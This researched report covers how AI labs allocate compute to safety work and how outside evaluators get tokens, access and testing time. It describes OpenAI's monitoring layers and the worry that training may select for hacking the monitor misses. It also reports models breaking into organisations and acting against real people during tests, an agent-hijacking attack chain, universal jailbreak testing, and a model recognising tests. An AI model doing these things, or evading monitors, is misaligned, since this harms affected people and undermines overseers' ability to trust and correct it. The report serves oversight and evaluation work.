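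OpenAI may find it easy to keep the literal promise by 2027. A fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 is probably a small amount by its present standards, and the company may already have used more than that if it counts all its safety work.

### What the labs' 2026 figures count

Anthropic published two percentages in September 2026 that news outlets described differently. Scripps News reported that Anthropic dedicates between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to "safety monitoring", depending on the task. The Indian Express reported that, during a sample week in July, safety received 6% of the compute for AI research and development and 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and development. The second account is more likely to be right because it explains why there are two numbers. On that account, they aren't a range for the whole company, and they cover safety in general,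 not just monitoring.

The 6% is therefore a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research, training and internal use. If the 6% applies to all of that, safety got about 4% of the company's compute, worth around $350 million over the half-year. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's figure to six months, and the true share is lower if Anthropic left its largest training runs out of "R&D".

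Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If the sample week in July fell during that review, safety may have had more compute than usual.

Chen of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5–10% from training to safety. This figure describes a change, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%. A gain of five percentage points could have raised safety's share from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 20%. If Chen meant 5–10% of training compute, the number of chips shifted also depends on how much of OpenAI's compute was going to training.

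OpenAI has also published a figure of about 20% that is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. If the monitored models use 30 units, monitoring them takes another 6. This does not mean that a fifth of OpenAI's compute goes to safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the extra compute as 20% on "aspects of training", which is close, because much of the monitored inference happens during training.

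On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

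Postponing a training run frees the chips it would have used, but a company with more demand than it can meet could use them to serve customers rather than give them to safety researchers. The staff moves are firmer evidence of a change in priorities, because engineers working on monitoring aren't working on the next model. Those engineers will also need chips, and Anthropic's July percentages are from before they moved.

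### Counting the people

Staff numbers are easier to estimate from outside, because people describe their jobs online. For an article carried by Mint in 2026, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the labs how many people they had working on safety. They declined to say, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies have more than 11,000 employees, so the safety staff are a little over 3% of the total.

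Glass.ai was generous in considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. But it would have missed anyone whose public profile didn't mention safety, and the columnist acknowledged that such a search gives only a rough approximation.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. It added that safety was part of all its key teams' work. xAI did not respond.

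The objection is partly reasonable. An engineer who trains a model to be honest may work on a training team and never mention "safety" on LinkedIn. The 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and recruitment. If half of the employees do technical work, safety's share of the technical staff is nearly 7%. But a company that disputes a figure and has the correct one could publish it.

Moving more than 100 other staff to safety work, as Anthropic announced in November, would nearly double its safety staff if Glass.ai's estimate of about 119 earlier in the year is right. The proportional increase would be much smaller if Anthropic already had several times as many, as its objection to the estimate may imply.

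### Monitoring against research

OpenAI's 20% for monitoring goes to several layers of checking. Small detectors called activation classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

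As of August 2026, OpenAI required this for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model makes a great many attempts at tasks and is rewarded for success, so there is a lot to monitor. After OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to any use of Astra with tools.

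This kind of monitoring needs more compute as the models do more work, whereas the compute a research project needs depends mostly on the experiment. In another invented example, a lab has 100 units of compute, and its agents use 25 of them for research and engineering. Monitoring takes 20% as much compute as the agents use, or 5 units, and safety research gets 4, so the lab can say that safety has 9% of its compute. The lab then doubles its use of agents to 50 units, which raises monitoring to 10. If the lab holds the safety budget at 9 units, monitoring alone exceeds it and leaves nothing for research. If the lab lets the budget grow to cover the extra monitoring, safety's share rises to 14%, but the researchers still have only 4 units.

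Labs are increasing their use of agents in this way. According to Scripps News, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time in September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for its monitoring overhead. The compute therefore has to come from OpenAI's own budget.

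thezvi quotes Altman as saying in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to both alignment research and its new monitoring systems. OpenAI had also paused many of its experiments until engineers could move them to more secure machines, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. That advantage wouldn't appear in any team's percentage of compute, but when most teams are waiting, being able to resume early can help more than a larger allocation.

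Spending on monitoring also makes some research more urgent. thezvi argues that monitoring limits the damage when a model is misaligned but does not fix the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens when the monitor catches an agent hacking during training. If the company discards that attempt and continues training, it may favour models whose hacking the monitor doesn't detect. Micah Carroll, replying for OpenAI, said the company was trying to be careful about this but still had many details to settle. Finding out how serious the problem is would take training experiments, which need the same chips as monitoring.

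Monitoring also takes people's time. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out that monitoring systems go down like any other software and that people stop reading alerts after too many false alarms. He still thought monitoring was highly effective with today's models, and he agreed with David Manheim's reply that it could be a critical part of the approach without solving everything. Monitoring can also help research by collecting real examples of misbehaviour to study, and better research could produce cheaper detectors.

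### A fixed share or allocation by need

With a guaranteed share of compute, the Superalignment team would not have had to make flex requests. It could have planned experiments lasting several months without arguing for compute again each quarter. Outsiders could also have checked whether OpenAI had kept its promise, if the company had said what the 20% was a share of.

But a safety team's needs change faster than a fixed share allows. A model that is about to be released needs a lot of testing in a few weeks, and an accident can create unplanned work. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Under a strictly fixed share, that compute would have come out of other safety work. A percentage is also a poor measure of whether the work is adequate, because ten per cent could be wasteful for a harmless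 model and far too little for a dangerous one.

OpenAI's present approach is closer to allocation by need. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Abdullahi quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company's requirements for safe development "vary with the level of risk that we see". The monitoring rule for Astra shows the advantage of this approach. Once OpenAI had decided that the model might be dangerous, the rule required the company to provide compute for monitoring, without any safety team having to ask.

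The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a broader version for AI systems that automate AI research. It would start with careful analysis to identify which automated activities could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and talent away from that activity. It could move them to research on making further automation safer, or to serving customers and developing new applications. The second option would slow the risky activity, but safety researchers would get none of the compute or talent.

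Allocating compute by need is difficult because measuring the need also takes compute. "The level of risk that we see" depends on how thoroughly the company tests. A safety team limited to 10 million tokens per run would have seen no model complete the UK AISI's simulated corporate attack, and its managers would have seen little reason to give it more compute. The managers who judge the need may also want to release the model.

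It therefore seems sensible to allocate compute differently for different kinds of safety work. Testing and monitoring suit allocation by need, because a lab can decide in advance what will trigger them, such as a new model or a certain level of hacking ability. Long-term alignment research has no such trigger, and its results may matter most for models that don't exist yet. It will usually look less urgent than work due this quarter, so it has more to gain from a guaranteed minimum.

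Labs can answer any minimum share of compute for safety by saying that safety work is spread across their teams. Anthropic said this about its staff and OpenAI about its 20%, and an OpenAI spokesperson has also said that several teams share the company's work on dangerous capabilities. Spreading the work makes sense because the people who train a model are often best placed to fix its behaviour, but it also makes a percentage very easy to meet. Suppose a lab's safety teams use 3% of its compute, and another 10% goes to general training work that makes the model both more reliable and more useful to customers. The lab can report either 3% or 13% without changing how it uses its compute.

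*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes figures that companies could report as AI takes over more of their research, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers use their time. The figures are meant partly to show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. To answer that question for compute, a lab would have to report research, testing and monitoring separately, with additional lines for work that serves two purposes and for compute lent to outside testers. It would also have to give the total in chip-hours over a full year.

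## How outside testers get compute

A lab's safety team competes with colleagues for the lab's chips, but most outside testers start with none. They need tokens to test closed models and hardware to test open-weight ones. Labs give free tokens to a few evaluators they know well and small allowances to some other researchers. Everyone else pays, though governments and grant programmes cover part of the cost.

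### Free tokens and work on site

As of November 2026, METR had not accepted funding from AI companies, but it used "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied them. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs that give outsiders access to non-public models or information usually do so under one-off contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms.

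In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts, METR's head Elizabeth Barnes says that labs give METR free model access for its evaluations, and that several also provide it for research between evaluations. The research access lets METR develop its methods without waiting for a lab to request a test. Barnes lists both kinds of access among METR's conflicting incentives, since a lab can withdraw them.

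METR could probably afford to buy many of the tokens it uses. A time-horizon estimate takes 1,000 runs, which would cost roughly $10,000 per model at about $10 a run, the average price of UK AISI's hacking tests. But labs don't sell tokens for unreleased models, so even a well-funded evaluator needs the lab's agreement to test one before release.

Evaluators also have to protect the credits and model access they receive. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys, the password a program uses to identify itself to a model provider, and used up a substantial amount of credit. The key worked only for public models. In May, METR saw attackers systematically probing its publicly accessible systems (METR, 2026). It treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The theft of a key to a helpful-only model could have done much more harm, so labs have good reason to ask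 about an evaluator's security before giving it such a key.

Some evaluators work on the lab's own systems instead. One METR staff member did this during the three-week attack on Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. Anthropic had earlier given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access, according to *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers*, a comparison of seven labs by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. On-site testers can use the lab's compute much as employees would, so they don't need credits. The lab decides whom to invite and can close their accounts.

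### Credits for researchers

Researchers without these connections can apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for API credits, which work like a prepaid balance. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) gives its terms as of 16 March. OpenAI's terms are on its programme's application page (as of August 2026), and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* adds details.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
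|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000, or more in rare cases | Up to $1,000 |
| Who can apply | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research |
| Topics | Safety and alignment only | Also fairness, social impact and misuse, among others |
| Review | First Monday of each month | March, June, September and December |
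| Models | Standard public models | Any public model |
| Exemption from usage rules | None through this programme | None, but researchers can appeal against a suspension |

Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It reserves the right to reject any of them and doesn't give reasons. OpenAI checks that the proposal fits the programme and that the applicant and institution are genuine. Successful applicants then wait about four to six weeks for the credits, so someone who applies in early April may not be able to start until July or August. By then, the model they planned to study may no longer be the newest.

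OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and researchers who change universities can't take them along. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) also forbid transfers, and by default free credits expire after a year. A customer who closes an account loses any remaining credits.

A $1,000 grant pays for very little agent testing. At $10 a run, it covers 100 runs, or ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who spends the whole grant on one model has about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The grant would cover less than a fifth of the cost of one pass through MLE-Bench's machine-learning competitions. Tests of short answers are much cheaper. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the same grant buys half a million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, which is plenty for a study of how a chatbot answers medical or political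 questions.

The amount has also stayed the same while tests have become more expensive. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list of the labs' efforts, already included $1,000 in credits from Anthropic around the time of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Agents now make good use of much larger token budgets, so the same money buys less of the testing that matters most for safety.

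In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found credit programmes only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind mentored outside researchers, but the institute found neither credits nor mentoring at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. This lack of support matters less at Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose leading models at the time had published weights, so researchers could run them without the company's help. xAI had published the weights of only an older model, though it has given tokens to METR.

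### Grants and the tester's own hardware

Testers of open-weight models need chips rather than the developer's permission. Testers at a university may have access to its chips, and others can rent them by the hour from a cloud provider. Cloud credits pay for rented machines, on which a researcher can run or retrain any model whose weights are public. API credits pay only for queries to a particular company's models.

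The Alignment Project, which the UK AISI launched in July 2025, offers money and both kinds of credit. It began with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported grants of up to £1 million per project and £5 million in credits for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By the first awards in February 2026, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* does not divide this total into cash and credits.

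More than 800 teams from 42 countries applied. UK AISI's staff shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty teams succeeded, about one in 13 applicants. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average award was £450,000, several hundred times the value of a standard credit grant. OpenAI and Anthropic both contribute to the project, but researchers apply to UK AISI rather than to the company whose model they may want to study.

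Only some of this money will pay for testing, because the projects also include work on economics, learning theory and the mathematics of training, some of which may need little compute. The project is also not a steady source of support. In February, UK AISI promised a second round, as did the UK government in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and UK AISI expected it to open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

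Labs have occasionally run grant programmes of their own. OpenAI offered $10 million for outside alignment research in 2023, and Anthropic paid outside developers to build new evaluations in 2024. Both were one-off schemes, so a team that hired engineers with the money had to find another funder afterwards.

### Government institutes

A government institute can hire permanent staff and buy computing power from a public budget. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes its computing resources as substantial. Private evaluators also receive public money. UK AISI has donated to METR, which also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

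For closed models, even a well-funded institute depends on an agreement with the developer. US CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to suggest safety improvements to their models, according to its parent agency, NIST. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary.

According to OpenAI, CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, under such an agreement, and attacked the released version in July 2025. Its experts found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using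 and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Finding this attack required people who understood both ordinary hacking and AI models, and more tokens alone probably would not have been enough.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. OpenAI gave it models with some guardrails removed and unreleased versions of the protections, and built custom configurations as the tests went on. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts for suspicious requests, so UK AISI could keep testing without losing access. The teams met about once a week.

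UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the protections much stronger by the end, and finding a universal attack required sophisticated methods and set off many alarms. An ordinary attacker, or an independent researcher trying the same thing for good reasons, would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

UK AISI and NIST confirmed the collaborations but referred readers to the companies' posts for examples. The details therefore come from OpenAI, which chose what to publish about its own product.

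OpenAI has since asked for more government testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) argues for a stronger CAISI and says the US federal government should lead the evaluation of the most advanced systems because no individual state has the necessary expertise, resources and access. This is part of OpenAI's case for a single national set of rules, which would suit the company better than a different set in every state.

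### Labs testing each other

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, each used the other's public API and relaxed some of its own safety filters so they would not block the tests.

Anthropic's report, by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), shows how much a lab can do with its own models. For the most laborious part of the work, a Claude model acted as an automated investigator, inventing situations and holding long conversations with the model under test, and another copy of Claude scored the results. Anthropic averaged its misuse scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, or about 52,000 turns in total, half of them written by the investigator. The investigator was a helpful-only version of Claude, which a researcher with a standard credit grant can't get.

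Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for false statements, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful. Neither company claimed an exact comparison, since each knew its own models much better.

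Even Anthropic, a well-funded tester, ran into practical limits. It left out o3-pro, then OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with the version of the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. It also had to drop the tests that required the models' private reasoning. OpenAI found its tests mostly easy to run but thought that shared testing software would make future exchanges easier. As of late 2026, the two companies do not appear to have made a second exchange public. One successful trial between two willing companies is weak evidence that rivals will test each other regularly, especially before release, when the results could delay a product.

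### How a poor service spoils results

A tester with enough tokens can still get a bad result if the service delivers them too slowly. Suppose a test needs 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each, or 5 billion in all. If the lab allows 2 million tokens a minute, the runs take about 42 hours. At 200,000 tokens a minute, they take more than 17 days, and a tester with a one-week window finishes only 40% of them. These numbers are invented, but Charnock and colleagues warn of this problem with rate limits on public models.

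Under OpenAI's researcher programme, recipients can ask for a higher limit. Those on the free tier first have to register a payment method, though their credits still cover the usage.

Timeouts can cause a subtler error. Testing software usually gives up on a request after a fixed time and records a failure. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), an audit of its own experiment, found that a 60-second limit in the testers' own software was enough by itself to make a provider's service look unavailable. This error could be especially misleading in a safety test, because hard questions tend to take longest to answer. If the software counts slow answers as failures, the model may look least capable on the tasks where testers most need to know what it can do.

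Answers can also vary when the model has not changed. Providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the calculations. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) examined how stable models were on shared services from four providers. On one of them, repeated passes over the same material, minutes apart, disagreed about 2.5% of the time. A separate experiment with one model on one type of chip showed that heavy batching can cause this much instability. The paper does not claim that batching caused the instability on the commercial services, where the researchers could not see the machines.

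With noise of this size, a tester should give little weight to a difference of one or two percentage points between models on a single run. Repeating the test helps because random errors tend to cancel out, but not if the provider has replaced the model halfway through, since the average then describes neither version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* points out that an outside tester could not tell a silent update under the same name from random variation.

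Testers can watch for changes to a model by asking it the same questions repeatedly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring system that collects a model's answers at intervals and measures how much two sets of answers differ. It then shuffles the answers between the sets many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. If that almost never happens, something has probably changed. The method needs only ordinary API access, and it found large differences between providers that offered the same model and within a single provider. But it can't show whether the provider changed the weights, the settings or a filter.

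*LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed exams for AI models, suggests hiding a few duplicate questions in the test as a low-overhead check. It also asks providers to identify the exact model version and freeze it until the exam ends.

A lab could also give the tester a dedicated endpoint, which is a fixed copy of the model running on chips reserved for the tester, with the same settings and filters throughout. Other customers' traffic could then no longer slow the test or change how requests are batched, and the tester could set timeouts long enough for the hardest tasks. If the lab kept the copy afterwards, another team could repeat the test, which is hard once an update has replaced the model. Anthropic already gives access to certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price.

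Reserving chips is expensive, and the main runs can take up only a small part of an evaluation, so chips reserved for the whole evaluation could sit mostly idle. It would make more sense for the lab to keep the model unchanged throughout and reserve chips only for the main runs.

The tester would still have to trust the lab to install the right model. A fixed copy might also behave differently from the product people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven models from three providers and could not confirm that the API and the chatbot ran the same version, even when the names matched. A tester who wants to know what the public can do with a model therefore has to test the public product too.

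### Researchers with no arrangement

Anyone can open an account and pay for tokens, but some safety research looks like an attack. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, probably hundreds of times and in many different ways. The provider monitors for such requests, which a criminal might also send, and may suspend the account. The researcher then loses access to the model during the study, and possibly to the tools they use for other work.

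*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed the rules of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. According to the brief, companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, and the leading companies' terms expose researchers to bans and possible legal action. Many of the companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

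The Stanford brief calls for a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules will not be punished for their work. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting one in March 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that even an implicit threat of a ban discourages people from showing that a system is unsafe. All three also worked on the Stanford brief, so the two publications largely present one group's case. But the companies' terms support the group's main point, because they give researchers no general exemption.

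Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have more protection than those who test AI models. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Many software companies have made similar promises. It is less clear that these protections cover asking a chatbot for dangerous advice, which isn't hacking in the usual sense.

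In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. It authorises good-faith testing and gives researchers legal protection, but only against companies that adopt it. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more of this testing, but a shared text would save each lab from writing its own.

The labs have so far preferred narrower exceptions. Under its terms of March 2026, Anthropic can exempt a researcher who already works closely with one of its employees. The employee starts an internal approval process, and if the exemption is approved, Anthropic labels the researcher's account. Other people who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which rewards finding weaknesses. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal, but an appeal helps only after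 the work has stopped.

The companies have a fair reason for caution, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher and a lab can't easily tell the two apart from their requests alone. Brundage and colleagues propose that the protection cover only auditors who follow established good practice, and that auditors remain answerable for harm they cause. A lab could check a researcher's identity and plans in advance and label the account, as Anthropic already does for its collaborators. The main burden would be staff time. Thousands of people apply for credits alone, so a lab would have to decide how many of them it had the staff to check.

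## How much access and time outside testers get, and what more would buy

A researcher with a lab's trust and plenty of tokens may still be unable to answer the question that matters, because they may have access only to the finished product, the lab may not explain how it trained the model, or the launch may be four days away. Charnock and colleagues sort these limits into access to the model, information about it, and time. In January 2026 they proposed standard names for different amounts of each, because the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

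### The three access levels

Testers with black-box access, who only exchange text with the model, can still have much more access than a customer. They may get checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the ability to turn safety classifiers on and off, and the model's raw reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. The reasoning can show whether a model failed a hacking task because it couldn't do it or because it refused to try.

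Grey-box access can also let testers fine-tune the model (retrain it on their own examples). White-box access adds gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Testers can use gradients to search for a change that brings out a hidden behaviour.

Information covers the training data, the set-up in which people will use the model, the lab's in-house tests, and its safeguards. A lab can disclose a little or a lot about each. For in-house tests, disclosure can range from a yes-or-no assurance to the complete reports and transcripts. OpenAI gave METR an assurance of this kind in 2025, when it confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Complete reports and transcripts would help an outsider tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

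Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and classifier switches | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the classifiers' responses | AL2 plus all internal values, gradients and the classifiers themselves |
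| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, an outline of the training data, a summary of in-house results, details of safeguards | AL1 plus in-house test methods and more detailed settings | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full in-house reports and transcripts |
| Window | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Tests it allows | Attacks and ability tests through text alone | Retraining to bring out hidden abilities, more precise measurement, targeted attacks on safeguards | Direct searches of the model's internals for hidden abilities or dishonesty |
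| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the result |
| Main security risk | Misuse of the helpful-only version | Leaks of ways round the safeguards, or of the model's size and design | Reconstruction of parts of the model |

Access to word probabilities lets testers make some measurements with far fewer responses. If a model answers "yes" to a question 1% of the time, a tester who sees only text would need about 400 answers to measure that rate to within roughly one percentage point, while a tester who sees word probabilities can read it from a single response. The reduction is much smaller in tests of agents, because an agent's behaviour depends on thousands of words and on what happens after each action.

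If a lab has trained a model to refuse, testers may never find wording that gets past the refusal, and they could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Fine-tuning the model on a set of compliant answers can remove the refusal. Text-only methods are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

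Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach of the leading companies, and there are precedents. Labs have sometimes let outsiders fine-tune a model or see its word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes details of their safeguards, including known weaknesses and classifier scores for requests. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so labs may have given more access in private.

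### What deeper access costs

A lab that gives an evaluator AL1 has to run several unreleased versions of a model and have somebody available to answer questions for at least four weeks. For AL2, the lab also has to run the tester's retraining jobs and keep the retrained copies secure. For AL3, the lab needs either an interface that exposes the model's internals without releasing the weights, or a place on site where outsiders can work. Other industries that admit inspectors use staff screening, escorts and document-reading rooms. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how many hours any of this would take, so it is hard to say how much it would burden a company with thousands of employees.

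Technical protection has drawbacks too. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run a tester's analysis without showing the tester the model or the lab the test. But the enclaves that Charnock and colleagues describe need everyone involved to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools are still too inefficient to use reliably on very large models.

These security risks are a reason to limit deep access but a poor reason to limit testing time, because two more weeks with the same API would expose little that the tester could not already see. The extra time would mostly require more supervision and, if the lab had scheduled the launch too tightly, a delay.

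Outside testers also have to spend time on security, especially when they get powerful models with the protections off. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and several of its teams worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. UK AISI could resume most evaluations only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause therefore lasted at least about four weeks, as long as the whole testing window in AL1.

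### How long testers have had

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's Code, which treats it as enough time for most evaluations. Few of the known windows are that long:

| Model | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Outside evaluators | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
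| GPT-5 (2025) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than two weeks, at most three | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than three weeks, at most five | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | The evaluator with the longest access | More than five weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | UK AISI | Three working days of testing | Anthropic |
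| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Apollo Research | At most ten working days | Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute got its figures by surveying the companies. Each figure is the longest period that any evaluator had, so the typical period was probably shorter. xAI's answer conflicts with the view of Charnock and colleagues that no leading company appeared to have given more than 20 business days. Outsiders can't check xAI's answer because the company did not name its evaluators.

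The companies were more generous with model access than with testing time. OpenAI and xAI both told the institute that they had given outsiders a helpful-only or similar version, which is one of the harder parts of AL1 to provide. Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters for testers. Google DeepMind and xAI also raised testers' rate limits above the public ones but didn't remove them. But OpenAI gave testers at most 15 business days, which is less than AL1 requires.

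Apollo tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deceive its developers. It got an early checkpoint on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another two days later, according to the system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's testing. The model was public by 9 February, so Apollo had at most ten working days before the launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) says some customers got the model "days before the rest of the world", so Apollo had little more time with it than they did.

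Exact testing windows for later models are hard to find. METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided, including the raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails, but does not state how long METR had. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a small group of trusted partners got them first, at the US government's request. Outside experts tested the safeguards during this preview, and OpenAI called the period before general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". A staged release gives testers more time, but some customers are already using the model, so the results can affect how widely the company releases it but not whether it is released at all.

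The US government asked for longer access in June 2026. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can voluntarily give federal agencies a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, about the same as the EU's 20 business days, but the US figure is a maximum, while the EU's is meant as a minimum. The order also covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. Agencies set that threshold through a classified process, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order doesn't publicly define the models it covers.

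An evaluator can also get no time at all. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. UK AISI has staff, money and a long record of useful findings, but these don't entitle it to test new models.

### What more time would buy

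A few days can still be useful. In its three days with Opus 4.6, UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of it. The model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But it was better than either of them at recognising tests. When UK AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it was right 80% of the time.

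UK AISI acknowledged that this makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It had also tested only a limited number of situations, all about sabotaging research.

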